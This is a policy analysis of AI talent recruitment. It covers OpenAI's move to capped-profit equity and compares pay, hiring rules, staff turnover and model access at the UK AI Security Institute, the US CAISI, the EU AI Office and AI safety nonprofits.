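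Staff were much cheaper. Sutskever planned to grow OpenAI from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. At the 2016 scheme's salary and target bonus of $300,000 each, 200 people would have cost $60 million a year.

Even that was more than OpenAI's donors were giving. Musk had been donating $5 million a quarter, which would have paid for about 67 people, with nothing left for computers. He stopped after the other founders refused to give him control of the proposed for-profit company. Altman testified that he and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

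OpenAI was also losing staff over pay. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that it lost people "pretty much only on comp" (compensation). By then, Goodfellow had returned to Google, less than two years after joining OpenAI, and Andrej Karpathy, another of its first researchers, had left to work on AI at Tesla, Musk's car company.

Brockman now wanted 900 people by the end of 2020, which would have cost $270 million a year at $300,000 each. A private lab could have paid much of that in shares. Almost 80% of Goodfellow's pay at Google had been stock, which Google could grant without spending cash. A nonprofit had to match such an offer with donated money, which put it at a disadvantage even with recruits who cared about the mission.

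In the same email, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit to keep it. He also reported some interest from potential donors and very large interest from potential investors.

### How equity with limited returns worked

In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Most of OpenAI's staff of about 100 moved to the new company, which the nonprofit's board controlled. Investors and employees could receive a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

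If S is the value of a stake when someone receives it, m is how many times over it has grown and c is the cap, then the holder gets

S × min(m, c).

The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated caps separately with each investor and employee, and people who joined earlier had higher caps. In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Sutskever compared the equity to a bond, because OpenAI's obligation would end once it had paid out the agreed amount. If OpenAI paid everyone in full, it would become purely a nonprofit again.

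Suppose an employee had a stake worth $200,000, with returns capped at 100 times that amount. If the stake grew 30-fold, she would get $6 million, the same as with ordinary shares. If it grew 500-fold, she would get $20 million and the other $80 million would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high should put off very few recruits, since most people choosing between job offers don't expect a 100-fold return and would be satisfied with one.

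Other terms could have cost staff more. All investors and employees had to agree that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if that reduced or eliminated payouts, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. Someone who cared only about money should have valued this equity a little less than ordinary shares, so offering it may have slightly favoured recruits who had other motives too.

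The new equity also lacked the main advantage of YC stock, because its value depended on OpenAI's own success. Staff who judged whether a model was safe to release could now gain financially from releasing it. To limit this problem on the board, OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes and barred those directors from voting on decisions where the interests of investors or staff might conflict with the mission.

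### Talent or computing power?

In 2019, OpenAI announced a new structure, partly so that it could offer employees startup-like equity. It expected to need to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers, and attracting and retaining talented people.

Later explanations have mostly been about the cost of computing. In his 2023 talk, Sutskever justified the structure by saying that data centres were expensive and that it was hard to persuade people to donate that much. OpenAI (2024) says it made the change because it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. In May 2026, Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When Musk's lawyer pointed out that Stanford University had raised $3 billion as a nonprofit, Altman replied that he didn't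 believe he could get $200 billion through philanthropy.

OpenAI had an obvious reason to emphasise computers in court. Musk's lawyers accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves, so an explanation based on what staff wanted to earn would have sounded worse than one based on the price of chips. But the emails from the summer of 2017 predate the lawsuit by years, and computing dominates them too. (The jury rejected Musk's claims, as Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports, but a verdict on legal liability doesn't settle which reason mattered more.)

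Ruwitch (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that the founders decided they needed a for-profit to attract top talent and raise large sums. During the 2017 negotiations, Brockman and Sutskever worried that the proposed pool of shares for employees was too small.

OpenAI sold stakes to investors to cover computing costs, but it could have taken their money and gone on paying its staff cash salaries. The most natural explanation for employee equity is that people were leaving for better pay, as Brockman wrote in a 2018 email. So OpenAI probably created the company mainly to fund computing and shared its profits with employees mainly to attract and keep them.

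According to the Daily Journal, Altman testified that OpenAI removed the limits on returns only after its leaders had changed their minds about what it needed to stay competitive. A reorganisation in October 2025 replaced capped stakes with conventional, uncapped equity. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists attracting and retaining talent as one of the reasons, along with raising capital.

### A real discount, or proof that mission is not enough?

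Optimists about mission-driven recruitment can point to Sutskever and Zaremba, who both turned down far more money elsewhere to join OpenAI when it had no products, no shares to offer and, by its founders' own account, little chance of outspending its rivals. Altman reported that the founding team welcomed DeepMind's offers as a test, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Without the mission, OpenAI would probably have had to pay the same people several times as much, or not hire them at all.

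Even after a 68% discount, OpenAI still paid one person $1.9 million, which few public employers could afford. The day after it launched, it raised salaries by more than half. Within weeks it abandoned its standard offer for Goodfellow, and two years later it was still losing people over pay.

Both accounts are right, but about different people. The mission was most effective at recruiting a handful of founders, who had the most influence over what OpenAI became and the most to gain if it succeeded. It was less effective at recruiting people who joined later, whose outside offers were rising, and OpenAI planned to hire hundreds of them.

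If pay had been its only problem, OpenAI might have stayed a nonprofit, though one that was smaller than its founders wanted and regularly lost some of its best researchers to Google. At $300,000 each, the 100 or so people who worked there in March 2019 would have cost about $30 million a year, which a few rich donors or a government could have afforded. OpenAI changed mainly because it needed to sell shares to buy computers, which a government laboratory wouldn't have to do. But the laboratory would still have to keep people who could earn several times as much elsewhere, without offering them a stake that might one day be worth billions.

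## How has the UK AI Security Institute hired people from private labs?

AISI has spent three years trying to hire sought-after AI researchers without offering them shares, which OpenAI found difficult as a nonprofit. It tests leading AI models before and after their release and studies ways to make AI safer. It has about 200 staff, roughly half of them technical. Its best-paid researchers earn nearly double the normal civil service salary, and it can hire some people without an open competition. This has been enough to attract a few senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the two best known, Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, left their full-time jobs at AISI after two to three years.

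### What AISI pays

AISI pays technical staff a base salary that follows central civil service pay bands, plus a technical talent allowance. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to their pension. The table shows the most someone could earn at each level, based on AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed on 30 September 2026.

| Level | Base salary | Largest allowance | Highest salary | Pension contribution | Total pay |
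| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £39,850 | £35,150 | £75,000 | £11,500 | £86,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £47,645 | £95,000 | £13,700 | £108,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £53,380 | £115,000 | £17,900 | £132,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £60,395 | £135,000 | £21,600 | £156,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 | £166,600 |

Level 3 starts at £65,000, so most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 before the pension.

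Staff receive the allowance with the rest of their salary and can spend it however they like, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The allowance's main drawback is that it doesn't count towards the pension. If it did, the contribution at level 7 would be £42,000 instead of £21,600.

The allowance adds 94% to the base salary at level 7, far more than NASA could add through its excepted positions. A researcher at that level can earn more than the director of the AI Security Institute. The salary range in the institute's June 2026 advertisement, *Director AISI*, started at £100,000, or about £129,000 with the pension.

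AISI has raised its top salary only once since it began hiring. In November 2023, it advertised jobs at £85,000 to £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. One of these, a job leading the analysis of AI safeguards, paid a base salary of £54,710 plus an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. By August 2025, the top salary was £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) advertisement.

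The total salary for a level 7 research scientist at the AI Security Institute was still £145,000 in September 2026. The institute's 2025 *Research Scientist* advertisement gives a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230 at that level. The base salary later rose by £5,835 and the allowance fell by the same amount. A new recruit therefore got the same salary as a year earlier, plus about £1,700 more in pension contributions if the contribution rate was the same. Pay at private labs was rising quickly over roughly the same period, so the pay cut for someone leaving a lab for the institute probably grew.

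A few people may earn more than these bands allow. PitchMeAI's *Want to get hired at AI Security Institute?* reproduces the 2025 research director advertisement, which mentions possible higher pay for that role. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that the £145,000 limit does not apply to senior leaders. We therefore can't assume that Irving or Leung earned £145,000.

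### Hiring without open competition

Civil service jobs normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. AISI asked for an exception to this rule in 2024, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), published by the regulator, the Civil Service Commission. The people AISI wanted to hire were used to employers that took about a week from application to first day at work.

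The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's department argued that the institute had to start work urgently and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed. The Commission then tried out "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for agreed types of role, as long as it put them through technical and behavioural interviews and reported on how it used the exemption. The Commission later allowed more exempt appointments and extended the approach to other organisations. It publishes every exemption it approves at the more senior grades.

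Hiring speed matters because candidates can only choose between offers they have. Suppose a researcher would take £145,000 from AISI over £400,000 from a private lab, but the lab's offer expires in a week and AISI needs two months to make one. She'll probably join the lab. Faster hiring lets AISI recruit people like her without raising pay, but it doesn't help recruit people who find the pay cut too large.

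The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so the exemption is less suited to offering permanent careers. Applying also takes time, since AISI's technical applicants submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews. The Commission doesn't report how long this takes or how many people AISI has hired under the exemption. Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, credited the new process with letting AISI compete for specialists sought after worldwide, but both AISI and the Commission had reason to present it as a success.

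AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but some jobs need a security check that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The 2025 research scientist job needed such a check, which would normally have ruled out someone who had spent their career in San Francisco. The red-team job needed only a basic check, though AISI strongly preferred people eligible for a higher one.

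### How large is the pay cut?

The biologists in Stern's study gave up about 25% of their pay to be able to publish. An AI researcher willing to take the same cut to join AISI would accept a salary of £145,000 over an outside offer of up to about £193,000 (£145,000 divided by 0.75). If she had an offer of £500,000, joining AISI would mean a 71% cut.

Both calculations leave out the pension. The next table includes it and compares AISI's top pay with the £2.3 million average at OpenAI's British subsidiary.

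| | Salary of £145,000 | Total pay of £166,600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside offer matched at a 25% discount | £193,000 | £222,000 |
| Discount against an offer of £500,000 | 71% | 67% |
| Discount against £2.3 million | 94% | 93% |

The £500,000 is only an illustration, and in the second column it is assumed to include any pension the private lab provides. On that basis, the researcher would join AISI only if she valued everything else about the job at £333,000 a year or more.

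The pension contribution may be worth less to her than it costs the government. The civil service scheme pays an income in retirement that depends on salary and length of service. A young American who expects to go home after two years would probably rather have the £21,600 in cash. For someone like that, the government package is worth between 67% and 71% less than the £500,000 offer.

The pay cut can be much smaller at junior levels, or disappear. For someone finishing a PhD whose best alternative is a university post, AISI's level 3 salary of £65,000 to £75,000 could be a pay rise. It is also far above the roughly £39,000 that the average London civil servant earned in 2023, according to The Stack. AISI's pay scale therefore probably works best for people early in their careers and worst for experienced lab researchers, who have the highest outside offers.

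AISI could afford to pay a few people much more. Its funding is £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. If it had 100 technical staff, all paid at level 7, their salaries and pensions would cost about £16.7 million, a quarter of its budget. Paying ten of them £500,000 each instead would add £3.3 million, or 5% of the budget. Paying all 100 that much would cost £50 million in total, and matching OpenAI's British average for all 100 would cost £230 million, more than three times the budget.

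So the effect on everyone else's pay is a bigger obstacle to hiring a few star researchers at £500,000 than the cost of their salaries, as in the earlier example of researcher D.

### Who came from private labs?

Nobody outside the AI Security Institute (AISI) seems to know how many of its staff came from private labs. Its website describes more than 100 technical staff with experience at leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs, but doesn't give a figure for each. "Experience" could also mean anything from an internship to years of running a team. AISI's red-team advertisement mentions colleagues who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but doesn't give their number either.

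Most of the people AISI names are leaders. Leung previously led OpenAI's Governance team. Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming a research director and then chief scientist at AISI. AISI also cites Chris Summerfield, another research director, among the leaders who link it to OpenAI, DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other leaders came from outside the private labs. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor and entrepreneur, and Adam Beaumont, interim director from 2025, had been chief AI officer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

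The Star reports that many of AISI's staff left multimillion-dollar pay packages. This is the strongest claim about how much they gave up, but the size of the cut depends on whether a "package" means annual pay or shares that vest over several years. If someone gave up $2 million a year (about £1.5 million), even level 7 pay would be a cut of about 89%. If the package was a $4 million grant of shares that vested over four years, the cut would be about 78%, before counting the old salary. The claim also leaves out everyone who turned AISI down or never applied.

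Leung is a clearer case. TIME's *Jade Leung* reports that she took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI in October 2023. She said she moved because she thought a body that represents the public, outside the companies that develop AI, should decide how to govern it. In August 2025, she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. AISI could offer her more influence over government than it can offer most of its researchers, so, like OpenAI's founders, she had more reason than later recruits to accept less money.

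AISI also gives people responsibility at a young age. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, is one of two leaders of its misuse red team, which tries to break the safeguards on AI models, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Leading such a team at 25 could greatly help someone's later career, whatever they think of the mission.

### Why Geoffrey Irving joined

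Irving wrote one essay about joining AISI and another about leaving it, which makes him the best-documented recruit from a private lab. He had worked on AI for about ten years and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training AI models to behave as people want, so his outside offers were probably very good.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for the move. The first was that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and he believed governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices when market pressure pushed them to hurry. He also thought he could achieve more at AISI than on a lab's safety team, because very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

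Irving was also uneasy about his work at the labs. Safety research there makes AI safer, but it also speeds up AI development. He thought the benefits outweighed the risks in many cases but found this hard to live with from day to day, and he described working at AISI as a personal relief. He enjoyed his colleagues too, a mixture of machine learning researchers, civil servants, lawyers and diplomats. (He rated the food as acceptable.)

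The first two reasons concern the mission and depend on AISI being part of a government. In his first few days, Irving advised on the wording of the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which he could hardly have done from a university. The relief came from leaving the labs and didn't depend on AISI.

Neither essay mentions pay, so we don't know how much he gave up or how much more he would have been willing to give up. Both encourage readers to apply to AISI, so he had little reason to dwell on the drawbacks.

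### What he thought he had misjudged

When Irving left DeepMind, he expected to do less technical safety research and more policy advice. He assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the labs, which had the best models and the most computing power. Irving (2026) calls this assumption "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. Some research needs deep access to models that only a lab can give, but he had wrongly treated that research as the most important. He now thinks that the labs' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations can try others.

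He also concluded that some of AISI's work is good because AISI is part of the government, and some is good simply because AISI is independent and full of talented people. A nonprofit can also offer independence, possibly with higher pay, but only the government can offer a role in making policy. A researcher who came mainly to do independent work therefore has less reason to stay.

His own job moved towards work that only the government could offer. At first, he spent about 80% of his advisory time on one research topic, how to make a structured argument that an AI system is safe. By the end, he spent about 80% of it advising teams across AISI. He called AISI his favourite job so far and said bureaucracy wasn't why he left. He thought friction with the rest of government had mostly decreased, because good results earned AISI more freedom to do things differently.

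### How long people stay

Irving announced in 2026, about two years after he started, that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He then founded a nonprofit called Sequent with other researchers from AISI and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. In June, Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461*. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the founders renamed it Resolution two weeks after the launch because a friend of his already ran a startup called Sequent.

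Besides its chief scientist, AISI lost Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from its alignment team. They were also among the founders, and more of their colleagues joined them. The team had run a £30 million grant programme for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Los Alamos and NASA gained from recruiting whole teams, but AISI lost staff this way, because a respected leader can take colleagues along when he leaves.

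The founders considered joining a private lab, which would have given them access to models and solved several other problems. According to Resolution's *Sequent scale and automation*, they decided against it because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm publicly if they found that alignment was too hard, and because they feared that a lab would gradually pull them towards the same work as everyone else. Irving didn't return to a lab even though he was moving to the region where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, which suggests that his commitment to AI safety outlasted his job at AISI.

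Resolution also shows how a nonprofit can compete with the government for the same people. The funder Coefficient Giving confirmed a $160 million grant to it six weeks after their first conversation, though $52 million of that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, though not enough to match the equity at private labs. It doesn't have to follow civil service pay bands. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and wants experienced researchers rather than people who still need a lot of mentoring, so it will compete with AISI most directly for senior staff.

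AISI's other leaders have changed quickly too. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted within the government in 2025, and Beaumont replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By September 2026, Henry de Zoete was AISI's third director in about a year. Leung stepped back from her full-time roles at the end of that month because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

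Ilott, Leung and Irving didn't leave for private labs, so none of these changes is a clear case of AISI losing a leader to higher pay. But public announcements don't cover the departures of less senior researchers, and AISI doesn't appear to publish staff turnover figures. Less senior researchers may also have more to gain than leaders from moving to a lab after a few years, since they would have government experience and many more years of high pay ahead of them.

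AISI doesn't ask for a very long commitment. The 2025 research director job required at least 12 months. The 2026 director job had an expected term of three years, which AISI said was not binding. A short stay limits a recruit's total lost pay. A researcher who gives up £333,000 a year loses about £667,000 over two years, but about £3.3 million over ten. However, short stays also mean that AISI has to find new people more often.

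The Star reports that recruitment is a challenge for AISI. Senior people are especially hard to find. In October 2026, four of the eight entries on its job board were open invitations to express interest rather than specific vacancies, including one for research directors. Irving ended his second essay by asking experienced researchers to take his old job. Higher pay alone might not solve this, since Resolution can pay more and still describes a shortage of experienced researchers as one of the main limits on how quickly the field can use its funding.

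### What happens if AISI loses access to new models?

AISI advertises early access to unreleased models from several companies as one reason to work there, which even the best-paying private lab can't offer. But companies provide this access voluntarily. AISI has no regulatory power, and the companies whose models it most needs to test are mostly American.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official as saying the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model to AISI. At the time, AISI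 was still promising applicants for its red-team job early access to models.

The interruption was short. On 11 October, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, so American companies could again give AISI early access without going against the government's wishes (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The episode still gave potential recruits a reason to value the access less, because AISI can't guarantee it.

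Suppose a researcher with a £500,000 offer values early access at £100,000 a year and the job's other non-pay benefits at £240,000. The total of £340,000 is just above the £333,000 she would need to accept level 7 pay. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that AISI will lose its access, early access is worth only about £75,000 to her. The total falls to £315,000, and AISI would have to pay her about £18,000 more, which the level 7 pay scale doesn't allow.

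## How have other governments and safety nonprofits fared?

AISI seems to have recruited better than its counterparts in other governments, but not because it pays more. Its American counterpart offers almost the same top salary but has less than a third as many staff and no permanent director. The European Union pays its AI specialists less than either. Safety nonprofits set their own pay, and in 2023 their better-paid American staff typically earned about as much as the top of AISI's scale.

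### What the American institute pays

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 to do much the same job as AISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

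NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a December 2025 vacancy for a research scientist at CAISI, with a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 a year. By February 2026, the top salary was $197,200, according to FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). AISI's salary limit of £145,000 is about $193,000.

The general US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in Washington in 2025. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that NIST can pay senior researchers more through special job categories. But federal pay is limited to around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

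Those special categories barely narrow the gap with private labs. Against an offer of $1.28 million, Anthropic's average yearly cost per employee, a salary of $197,200 is a discount of 85%. At $250,000 the discount is still 80%. (Counting federal pension contributions would lower both figures a little.)

### Why CAISI is so small

AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Since AISI employs about 200 people, CAISI probably employs fewer than 70.

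CAISI has about $15 million to spend this year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee on $195,200 costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the whole $15 million would pay for 43 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI could not have afforded AISI's roughly 100 technical staff even if all of them had wanted to come, so we can infer little from its size about how many researchers would accept its salaries.

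### Who joined and who left

The institute appointed five senior people in April 2024, and the best known was Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. GovExec (2024) describes him as a former OpenAI leader who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. At least three of the others came from universities or elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

A private lab would probably have paid Christiano far more than the nonprofit or the government. He was still at CAISI in July 2026, after a change of president and more than two years there, about as long as Irving stayed at AISI.

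The institute's directors have not stayed as long. Elizabeth Kelly, the first, negotiated agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She left in February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

Later that month, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Probationary employees are mostly recent recruits, and they made up most of the AI Safety Institute's staff because it was little more than a year old. Fortune (2025) put the planned cuts at up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. These reports described a plan, and the institute, later renamed CAISI, kept at least some of its technical team. Still, the plan showed potential recruits that a new government could try to dismiss its newest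 specialists within weeks of taking office.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said the department had decided to go in another direction. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by MeriTalk, the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

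Most of the cases so far concern whether a lab researcher would accept a public salary. Burns did accept one, but the government removed him, apparently because of where he had worked before. That makes the job riskier for anyone else from a lab, because a researcher who gives up $2 million in unvested shares would not get them back if the new job ended after four days.

Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting director since then.

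### Less freedom to publish

In June 2026, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer. NIST has advertised for a research scientist whose duties include writing papers and publicising findings, so a recruit could have joined partly to do work that the administration then restricted.

If CAISI's staff value publishing as much as Stern's biologists did, someone on the top salary would need about $61,000 more a year to give it up. The comparison is rough, since a ban on publishing model assessments might not cover all their research. But the federal pay scale makes it hard for CAISI to compensate them.

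CAISI is also losing some independence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. A researcher who joined to give the public honest test results would probably worry more about interference with the findings.

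### How CAISI hires

NIST can hire for CAISI under "direct-hire authority", which the government grants for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. NIST doesn't have to rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. Like AISI, which is exempt from open competition, NIST can therefore skip the slowest parts of government recruitment.

The terms after hiring are less attractive. A recruit may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless someone certifies in writing that keeping her "advances the public interest". Managers may consider the agency's needs as well as her performance, so she could lose her job despite doing good work. NIST can extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition.

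Unlike AISI, CAISI recruits only its own country's citizens. This makes recruiting harder because many of the field's best researchers in the United States were born elsewhere, and raising salaries would not fix the problem.

### The US Tech Force

A larger American programme, the US Tech Force, is recruiting people for technology jobs across the government. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, launched it in December 2025 with a plan to hire about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers. They serve for two years and earn $150,000 to $200,000, according to MeriTalk. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said the appeal was a chance to do good for the country and to "advance your career".

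An earlier programme, the AI Talent Surge, hired about 250 people in the year to October 2024, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. The Biden administration had planned to hire more than 500 others over the following year, but by February 2025 Lawfare judged that the threatened dismissals at NIST had put that plan at risk.

Kupor told Fortune (2025) that he wanted the first Tech Force recruits at work by the end of March 2026. OPM gave agencies its first lists of eligible candidates only that month, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). FedScoop reports that the first recruits started in May, about five months after applications opened. Although that is quick for a new federal programme, it is a long wait for someone with a lab offer that expires in a week.

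Even if OPM reaches 1,000, we won't learn much about AI researchers. The first lists were for software and data engineers, and $150,000 may be close to what many of them could earn elsewhere at the start of their careers. The Tech Force is more useful as an example of how to borrow staff. Technology companies have agreed to lend it some employees for temporary government roles, much as the armed forces lent officers to NASA. These employees keep a job to return to, which removes one of the biggest drawbacks of leaving a lab.

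### The European AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the European Union's AI Act. The office is now looking for technology specialists who can test models, investigate possible violations and assess risks such as cyberattacks. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 posts in 2027, if the budget allows. These include lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so technical recruits will number well below 40.

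The technology specialists will be contract staff in Function Group IV, the highest of the Commission's four groups for such staff. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, recently advertised a budget administration job on the same type of contract, with a basic salary of €4,449 to €6,445 a month, or about €53,000 to €77,000 a year. AISI pays a technical talent allowance to avoid this situation, in which an AI specialist earns the same as an administrator of similar rank.

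The job pays more than its basic salary suggests. The European Commission exempts staff from national income tax and charges its own tax instead, and people who move to Brussels may get an expatriation allowance. Someone with a £500,000 offer from a private lab would still give up most of that pay by joining the Commission, though a European postdoctoral researcher might get a raise.

The AI Office also has some better-paid posts. In May 2025, the European Commission (2025) advertised a temporary agent post there at any grade from AD5, the entry level for administrators, to AD12, a senior grade. This range lets the office pay much more for experience without changing the pay scale.

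Contract staff start on a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a total of six years. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass a computer-based test. The Commission keeps applications in a database, searches it when a post becomes vacant and invites the best matches to take the test or attend an interview. People who applied by the September 2026 deadline may therefore wait until well into 2027 for an offer. An earlier round was meant to be faster. Its call for applications came out in December 2024, and recruits were due to start from spring 2025.

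It is hard to say whether any of this has worked. The Commission's recent notices give the number of posts it hopes to fill but not how many specialists it has hired, where they came from or how many declined an offer.

The AI Office has an advantage over AISI and CAISI because it can legally require companies to provide information, order them to correct problems and fine them. Researchers there who want to examine powerful models don't have to rely on the companies' goodwill, although the law doesn't guarantee the kind of close cooperation before release that AISI has had.

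### What safety nonprofits pay

American nonprofits must disclose the pay of their leaders and of certain other employees who earn more than $100,000. In the tax filings of organisations working on AI safety and effective altruism, the most common level of disclosed pay in 2023 was about $178,000. That is high for a charity, and about the same as the top of the range AISI advertised that year, £135,000, which only its most senior technical recruits could get.

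The filings somewhat overstate what nonprofits pay. They leave out many employees who earned less than $100,000 and include executives, who aren't comparable to AISI's researchers. Some of the organisations don't work mainly on AI. Lab pay has risen steeply since 2023, so a nonprofit that still paid $178,000 would now be paying 86% less than Anthropic's average.

Pay differs a lot between similar organisations. Redwood Research and FAR AI, for example, are AI safety research groups of comparable size, but they have paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles. The most likely reason is that some nonprofits have more money than others. If so, a nonprofit's salaries depend partly on its funding, and we can't treat them as the least that people would accept to work on AI safety.

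None of these organisations can offer shares that might be worth millions. But a nonprofit with a willing donor can raise one person's salary without asking a finance ministry or giving thousands of civil servants the same raise. Irving's nonprofit, Resolution, is already using that freedom.

### Where their staff come from

Tax filings record what people earned but not where they worked before, so most evidence of where staff came from is in announcements of senior hires. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, appointed Devin Kim, a former leader at the AI lab xAI, as its president. The center's new Frontier Security Institute then recruited Jeremy Pelter, a former acting Commerce Secretary, and Aaron Frank, who had worked at the policy research organisation RAND.

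These examples suggest that people move between labs, nonprofits and government in several directions. Christiano went from a lab to a nonprofit and then to the government, some of Resolution's founders went from the government to a nonprofit, and Kim went straight from a lab to a nonprofit. Nonprofits may compete more strongly than labs with public employers for people who have already decided to work on safety, because nonprofits can offer them the same purpose.

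Senior appointments are a poor guide to the choices other staff make, because organisations announce when they hire a president from xAI but rarely when a junior researcher leaves for an AI company.

### Which differences matter?

The table compares these employers on the features most likely to affect a recruit's decision.

| Employer | Pay | Hiring | Job security | Access to models | Independence |
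| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Up to £145,000 (about $193,000) for most technical staff | No open competition for some roles | Fixed terms for people hired under the exemption | Voluntary, briefly interrupted in 2026 | Part of government, with close links to ministers |
| CAISI | Up to $197,200 in recent advertisements | Direct hire, citizens only | Possible one-year trial, appointments of limited length | Voluntary | Under growing White House influence |
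| US Tech Force | $150,000 to $200,000 | About five months to the first starts | Two years | Depends on the agency | Depends on the agency |
| EU AI Office | About €53,000 to €77,000 basic pay for contract specialists | Test and database, EU citizens only | One year, extendable to six | Legal power to demand information | Part of the Commission |
| Safety nonprofits | Often about $178,000 for better-paid staff in 2023 | No civil service rules | Depends on donors | Only if a lab agrees | Free of government, but not of donors |

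The difference in budgets can explain why AISI is so much bigger than CAISI, but pay can't, because their top salaries are almost the same. Citizenship rules also exclude people who might have accepted. And we know that CAISI lost at least one recruit from a private lab because of politics, since Burns had already taken the job.

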